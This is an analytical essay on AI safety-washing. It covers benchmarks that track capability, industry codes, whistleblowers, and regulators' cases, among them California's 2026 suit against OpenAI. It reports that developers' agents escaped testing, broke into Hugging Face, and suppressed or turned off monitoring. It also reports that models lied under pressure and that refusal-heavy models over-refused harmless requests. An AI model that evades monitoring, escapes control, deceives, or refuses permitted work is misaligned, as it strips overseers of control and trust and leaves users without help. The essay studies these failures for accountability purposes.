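In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade, the program had no independent inspections and no real punishment for members that ignored the codes.

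Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for plant size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable companies, and after the program began they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied 1988 to 2001 with a method meant to separate the program's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

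The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than half. Explosions and leaks are conspicuous, damage the company's equipment and injure its workers, so members had reason to use the codes that prevented them. Most neighbors, however, can't tell how much of a toxic chemical a plant releases on an ordinary day. If AI developers follow the same pattern, an industry code may do a good deal to prevent embarrassing break-ins but much less to improve work that no one will notice.

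Certification has worked better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Independent inspectors must examine a plant before certifying it and return regularly afterwards. Michael Toffel found that the standard attracted American plants that already polluted less, and that they improved further after adopting it. The plants choose and pay their inspectors, the same arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat, so payment alone doesn't determine whether a certificate works. A plant must also build and maintain a management system before it can pass, which is a greater burden for a plant that has neglected environmental management.

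### Selective disclosure of pollution

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) measured a common form of greenwashing among 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries. They calculated the share of relevant kinds of environmental damage that each company reported, first counting every kind equally and then weighting each by the harm it did. A company that reports nine of ten kinds but omits the one that causes 80 percent of its damage scores 90 percent on the first measure and 20 percent on the second. The 70-point difference measures how much more open the company appears than it is.

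In a study covering 2004 to 2007, the most damaging companies were less likely to report selectively, especially in countries where they faced more outside scrutiny. These companies might be expected to hide the most because they have the most to hide. The study can't prove that scrutiny caused the difference, but it suggests that companies are more careful about what they claim when they expect someone to check.

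Outsiders could check an industry's pollution reports for omissions because they knew which kinds of pollution it produced. An AI developer's reports are harder to check this way because outsiders usually don't have a full list of its tests and incidents, so they can't tell what it has left out.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Ren and colleagues tested whether standard safety benchmarks measure safety or a model's general ability. If a larger model automatically scores better, a developer can advertise the higher score as safety progress without doing any safety work.

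The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings were identical, zero means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to look less safe.

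| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists tricks for getting past its safeguards | −31.4% |
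| Sycophancy | does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the first three benchmarks in the table were about as closely related to capability as capability tests were to one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They got similar results when they used the amount of computing power used in training instead of the capability score.

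The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of test. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time on answers given with 70 percent confidence. Across language models, one standard measure of calibration had a 20.1 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation because it also gives credit for correct answers. A developer that wanted to show progress on calibration could choose the Brier score and improve it by training a more accurate model.

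Highly correlated scores can still be accurate. A model that knows more does repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. But customers can't treat the improvement as evidence that the developer made a special effort on safety. The figure of around half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, since the study included GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions that some researchers used to study how people might supervise superhuman AI.

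These models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may not hold for current ones. Later work has made some tests harder to inflate. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to say something false, for example in a press statement, then asked neutral questions to find out what they believed. A model counted as lying if its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3 percent with the accuracy of their beliefs and at −59.9 percent with their honesty. A developer evidently could not improve its honesty score just by training a larger model.

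The wider problem remained in September 2026. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to each other, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of refusal, by contrast, measured something distinct, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

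One of the most popular bias tests appears to measure reasoning. For example, a question might state that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct reply is that the question has no answer. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this test's accuracy score is often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

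Developers can also choose among agent-safety benchmarks that rank the same model very differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on one and last on part of another, where it recognized only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless. The first benchmark measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can look safe partly because it isn't good at completing tasks. On the other benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models on the headline score. The paper tested each model only once per benchmark, but the always-"unsafe" program's score can be calculated without a run.

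### Whistleblowers

Employees can often see that a safety claim is false long before outsiders can. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed more of them than the securities regulator did. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is consistent with the idea that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

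Even a modest increase in the chance of exposure can make a penalty deter false claims. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 4 to 9.5 percent was enough to deter a company that could pay at most $1 billion. Rewards help most when a developer's promises are specific, because an engineer can more easily prove that a company stopped its monthly model tests than that it no longer takes safety seriously.

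Developers can deter employees from speaking up. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that could strip them of valuable shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI apologized and dropped the terms. The next year, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company for sending subpoenas to supporters of AI regulation, saying he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone and said the subpoenas concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 probably made its remaining staff more cautious, whatever the reasons.

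### Federal cases about exaggerated AI claims

American regulators have punished companies for exaggerated claims about AI, but mostly claims about what it could do rather than how safe it was. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning. In 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

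These claims were easy to test by checking whether the software did the work. A claim such as "Our safeguards keep the risk acceptably low" is much harder to disprove, and courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

In November 2024, the FTC challenged claims closer to safety. It accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners found weapons. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Letting customers cancel hurts a seller in proportion to the business it won with the claim. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine one that breaks a settlement.

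On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The investigation could matter even without a penalty, because the agency can demand a company's internal documents and compare them with its public statements.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The case is the clearest attempt so far to treat a leading developer's safety assurances as deceptive business statements.

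California's first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second claim is that this testing was a public nuisance because it endangered many people. Only the first claim concerns safety-washing, since a developer could create a public nuisance while being honest about its testing.

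The most damaging allegation may be that OpenAI told the state about more losses of control than it disclosed to the public. According to California, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, and a developer could reasonably publish only the serious ones if it said it was doing so.

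California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of stonewalling the state's investigation. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

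The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations than that. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as violations. That is close to the $317 million that deterred the careless developer in the earlier example.

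OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. He says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehavior by agents.

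KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) supports OpenAI's point about its rivals, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That point is a weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. No court has ruled on either claim.

Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's case, filed on June 1, 2026, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and names its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Executives who might have to pay personally have more reason to check a safety claim before they make it.

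### Whether liability discourages honest disclosure

California built part of its case from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and a later research paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In September, OpenAI had promised to favor transparency about incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Its lawyers may now regret that promise, and other developers may conclude that they should publish less.

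Suppose a developer discovers a failure nobody else knows about. If it publishes the failure, it has a 50 percent chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $60 million, so publishing costs it $30 million on average. If it stays quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes the failure. In that case, the developer is certain to face the lawsuit and also pays an extra penalty for hiding the failure.

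Without an extra penalty, hiding the failure costs a company only $6 million on average. The penalty would have to be at least $240 million to make disclosure cheaper. If whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 30 percent, $40 million would be enough. If courts instead halved the cost of the lawsuit for companies that came forward, the necessary penalty would be $90 million. So liability discourages disclosure mainly when it is the same whether a company reports a failure or hides it.

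American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential safety program can usually avoid a penalty. Some evidence on lawsuits comes from hospitals. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. The monthly rate of new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and patients who know a hospital may be more forgiving than a state attorney general, but disclosure evidently did not cause a surge in claims.

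Companies can also avoid liability by promising less. Some businesses have stopped publicizing their environmental goals, a practice known as "greenhushing", because they fear being accused of greenwashing. In a 2022 survey by the climate consultancy South Pole, about a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicize them. An AI developer that stopped publicizing its safety goals would mislead nobody, but customers would lose one of the few ways to compare it with other developers.

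The California case will probably do less harm to disclosure if the court focuses on the assurances OpenAI gave and what it withheld. The judge could then count its published incident reports in its favor. If the court treats each published incident as another violation and ignores incidents that other companies never reported, developers will learn that keeping records is dangerous.

### Whether the signals have become weaker or more demanding

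The evidence of drift into safety-washing is strongest for signals that developers write or choose themselves. Several companies have loosened their safety frameworks or withdrawn pledges to pause, and most lost little identifiable business. Developers still report a bias score that seems to measure reasoning. Trust also becomes more valuable as the market grows, so a signal that was too expensive for a careless developer to copy in 2023 may be worth copying now.

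Outsiders' access, by contrast, has grown from informal tests of GPT-4 in 2023 to METR employees working inside Anthropic in late 2026. Competition helped, because Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators soon after it was made. But OpenAI's first agreements fell well short of his promise, which is what we would also expect from the first route to safety-washing.

Scrutiny probably did more than competition to persuade both companies to let evaluators in. They did so after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, while regulators and hundreds of researchers were paying close attention. The chemical industry also began its program after a disaster, and for years its members faced little threat of punishment for ignoring the codes. A similar decline in AI could be hard to notice at first, because developers would still be hosting evaluators. Customers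 should look for published reports that a developer would have preferred to suppress. If every large developer hosts evaluators in 2028 and none of the reports contains serious criticism, it is more likely that the evaluators have become lenient than that all the developers have become careful.
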